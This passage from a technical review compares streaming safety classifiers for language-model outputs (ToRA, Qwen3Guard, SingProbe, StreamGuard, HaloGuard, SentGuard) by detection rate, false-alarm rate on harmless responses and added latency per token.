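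ToRA loads each shared weight once for both paths, so its savings come mostly from reduced memory traffic, as with SASA's candidates. The paper estimates that the verifier adds 41% more arithmetic, but the time per token rises by only 3.5%, which lowers the generator's speed from 336 to 325 tokens per second. Running the smallest Qwen3Guard beside the same generator increases the time per token by 86%, which lowers the speed to 181 tokens per second.

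This comparison favors ToRA because the separate guard is as large as the generator. With a generator of 8 billion parameters, the same guard would add less than a tenth to the weights that must be loaded. Zibakhsh and colleagues acknowledge that ToRA's advantage may also shrink on a server that handles many responses at once.

They froze the generator and ran it once on each response to obtain its hidden states, keys and values. They then trained only the corrections and the classifier, 2.43 million parameters in all. They labeled each response at the end and at up to 128 random positions. To find where each unsafe response became unsafe, they used the smallest streaming Qwen3Guard model, which identified such a point in 88% of them. In the rest, they labeled the random positions safe and only the end unsafe.

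ToRA needed the labels at random positions to reliably detect unsafe responses during streaming. With a label only at the end, it classified complete responses equally well but detected 19.9% of the unsafe ones during streaming, compared with 83.5% with the additional labels. A good score on complete responses therefore doesn't show that a guard works midway. The onset marks mainly made detection earlier. In a single trial without them, ToRA detected 85.0% of unsafe responses, but with a median delay of 25 tokens instead of 5.

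Zibakhsh and colleagues chose a threshold at which the guard flagged at most 5% of 1,703 safe responses, and a stricter one that allowed 1%. They counted flagged responses rather than flagged tokens. They then tested the guard on 813 unsafe responses that Zhao and colleagues had collected, in which people had marked the first unsafe sentence.

The table also includes SingProbe, an open-source guard from Ant Group. It runs a small classifier on the hidden states of three generator layers without changing them. The safe responses come from BeaverTails, a collection of questions and answers with human safety labels.

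| Measure | ToRA | Qwen3Guard, 0.6B | SingProbe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe responses detected, 5% limit | 83.6% | 84.7% | 71.8% |
| Median delay, 5% limit | 5 tokens | 7 tokens | 7 tokens |
| Safe BeaverTails responses flagged, 5% limit | 8.3% | 8.6% | 4.8% |
| Unsafe responses detected, 1% limit | 59.5% | 61.0% | 48.5% |
| Median delay, 1% limit | 8.3 tokens | 17 tokens | 12 tokens |
| Safe BeaverTails responses flagged, 1% limit | 1.8% | 1.9% | 1.3% |
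| Added time per token | 3.5% | 85.9% | 1.6% |

ToRA detects about as much as the separate guard with a small fraction of the computation. Both lose about a quarter of their detections when the false-alarm limit is lowered from 5% to 1%. ToRA and Qwen3Guard exceeded their false-alarm limits on BeaverTails, so a threshold set on one dataset doesn't guarantee the same false-alarm rate on another.

SingProbe's lower detection rate could come from its training data, which isn't public. To check, Zibakhsh and colleagues trained a probe on the same three layers with ToRA's data and end-of-response labels. Its F1 on complete responses was 72.5, compared with 81.5 for ToRA. Safety is evidently harder to detect from the generator's unchanged hidden states than from states that have passed through adapted layers. But SingProbe clearly beat ToRA on its own benchmark. The same language model labeled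 both that benchmark and SingProbe's training data, which may have helped SingProbe.

### How often do guards interrupt harmless answers?

The next table gives the main results. The last column shows false alarms on XSTest, the hardest of these tests for a guard that reacts to alarming words.

| Guard | Test | Unsafe responses detected | Timing | Harmless responses flagged | Harmless XSTest responses flagged |
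|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, 8B | 813 unsafe responses | 92.1% | 89.9% by the end of the unsafe sentence | – | 4.6% |
| StreamGuard, 8B | 813 unsafe responses | 95.1% | 92.6% by the end of the unsafe sentence | – | 4.5% |
| HaloGuard 2.0 | six benchmarks | 80.5% | not reported | 14.3% | 5.4% |
| SentGuard | five benchmarks | 90.5% within two sentences | sentence 1.7 on average | 7.4% | 4.6% |
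| ToRA, 5% limit | 813 unsafe responses, safe BeaverTails | 83.6% | median delay of 5 tokens | 8.3% | not reported |

The guards' false-alarm rates on XSTest are too close to rank them. The test has about 368 harmless responses, so 4.5% is 17 false alarms and 5.4% is 20. Yu and colleagues measured a rate of 3.8% for the same Qwen3Guard model that scored 4.6% in the StreamGuard paper. ToRA has a higher F1 on XSTest than the smallest Qwen3Guard (91.8 compared with 83.8), but F1 also counts missed unsafe responses, so we can't tell from it how many harmless responses ToRA would interrupt.

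In the 813-response test, the first sentence is already unsafe in 91% of examples, so the test barely measures whether a guard can wait through a long, harmless opening. The test also contains no harmless responses, so a guard that stopped every response at the first token would score 100% on both detection and timing.

HaloGuard's error rates vary widely between tests. It flagged 27% of the harmless responses in Aegis 2.0, a safety collection from NVIDIA, and missed 30% of the unsafe ones in WildGuardTest. Some of these errors may be due to the benchmarks. When Lenin and colleagues reviewed 3,107 errors made by an earlier version, they judged only two-thirds to be genuine. The rest involved wrong labels or a different idea of what is unsafe.

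False alarms are much rarer in everyday use. *SingProbe Technical Report* gives average rates of 0.01% to 0.04% for responses to mathematics problems, programming tasks and general questions. False alarms are concentrated in sensitive subjects, and *FreoStream* (2026) lists the blocking of sensitive but harmless content as one of two major weaknesses of streaming guards. Individual words can also trigger false alarms, as Lenin and colleagues found with "coke" as a drink and "kill the lights".

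As with toxicity filters, most interruptions can be wrong when unsafe responses are rare. If one response in 1,000 is unsafe, ToRA will interrupt about 60 harmless responses for every unsafe one it interrupts at the 5% limit, and about 17 at the 1% limit. Setting the threshold to stop responses very early interrupts even more harmless ones. With such a threshold, the guard in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) interrupted 95.0% of harmful answers but also 28.5% of harmless ones.

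### Can the guard keep up?

A guard with its own network can check one token while the generator produces the next, so it adds no delay if it is at least as fast as the generator. Kavumba and colleagues measured 9.8 milliseconds per token for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 generator on an H100 graphics card. The largest StreamGuard needs 9.5 milliseconds, so it barely keeps up. A 1-billion-parameter version based on Google's Gemma needs 3.7 milliseconds. It missed fewer unsafe responses than the largest version (3.5% compared with 4.9%) but flagged slightly more of the harmless XSTest responses (5.2%).

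Lenin and colleagues report that HaloGuard takes 0.37 milliseconds per token. They obtained this figure by dividing the time for one step, 23.7 milliseconds, among 64 responses processed together, so it measures hardware time per response. Each response still waits the full 23.7 milliseconds for a verdict, and a step takes 22.2 milliseconds even with a single response. At that speed, HaloGuard would need 11 seconds to check a 500-token response that the Llama generator wrote in 5 seconds. Lenin and colleagues expect that better-optimized software would shorten the step considerably.

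If a guard checks text more slowly than the model generates it, the program must either show unchecked text or make the reader wait. SentGuard never shows unchecked text, but the delay is small because a check takes 36 milliseconds, usually less time than the model needs to generate the next sentence. In a simulation, the complete response arrived 36 milliseconds late at speeds of up to 160 tokens per second and about 100 milliseconds late at 320. Readers must also wait for the first sentence to be finished and checked, which takes roughly half a second for a sentence of about 10 tokens at 20 tokens per second.

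Systems with token-level guards usually show text immediately, so readers may see a few unsafe words before the response stops. Lenin and colleagues recommend a short buffer where even a few unsafe words are unacceptable.

With a buffer, the program can also rewrite a response instead of ending it. Zhao and colleagues combined Qwen3Guard with an existing method that holds back 40 tokens. When the guard detects a problem, the program goes back, prompts the generator to reconsider and tries again, up to five times. On a set of mostly harmful prompts, the share of safe responses rose from 47.5% to 85.7%, according to a larger Qwen model, and the quality rating also rose. Readers waited for 70 more tokens on average.
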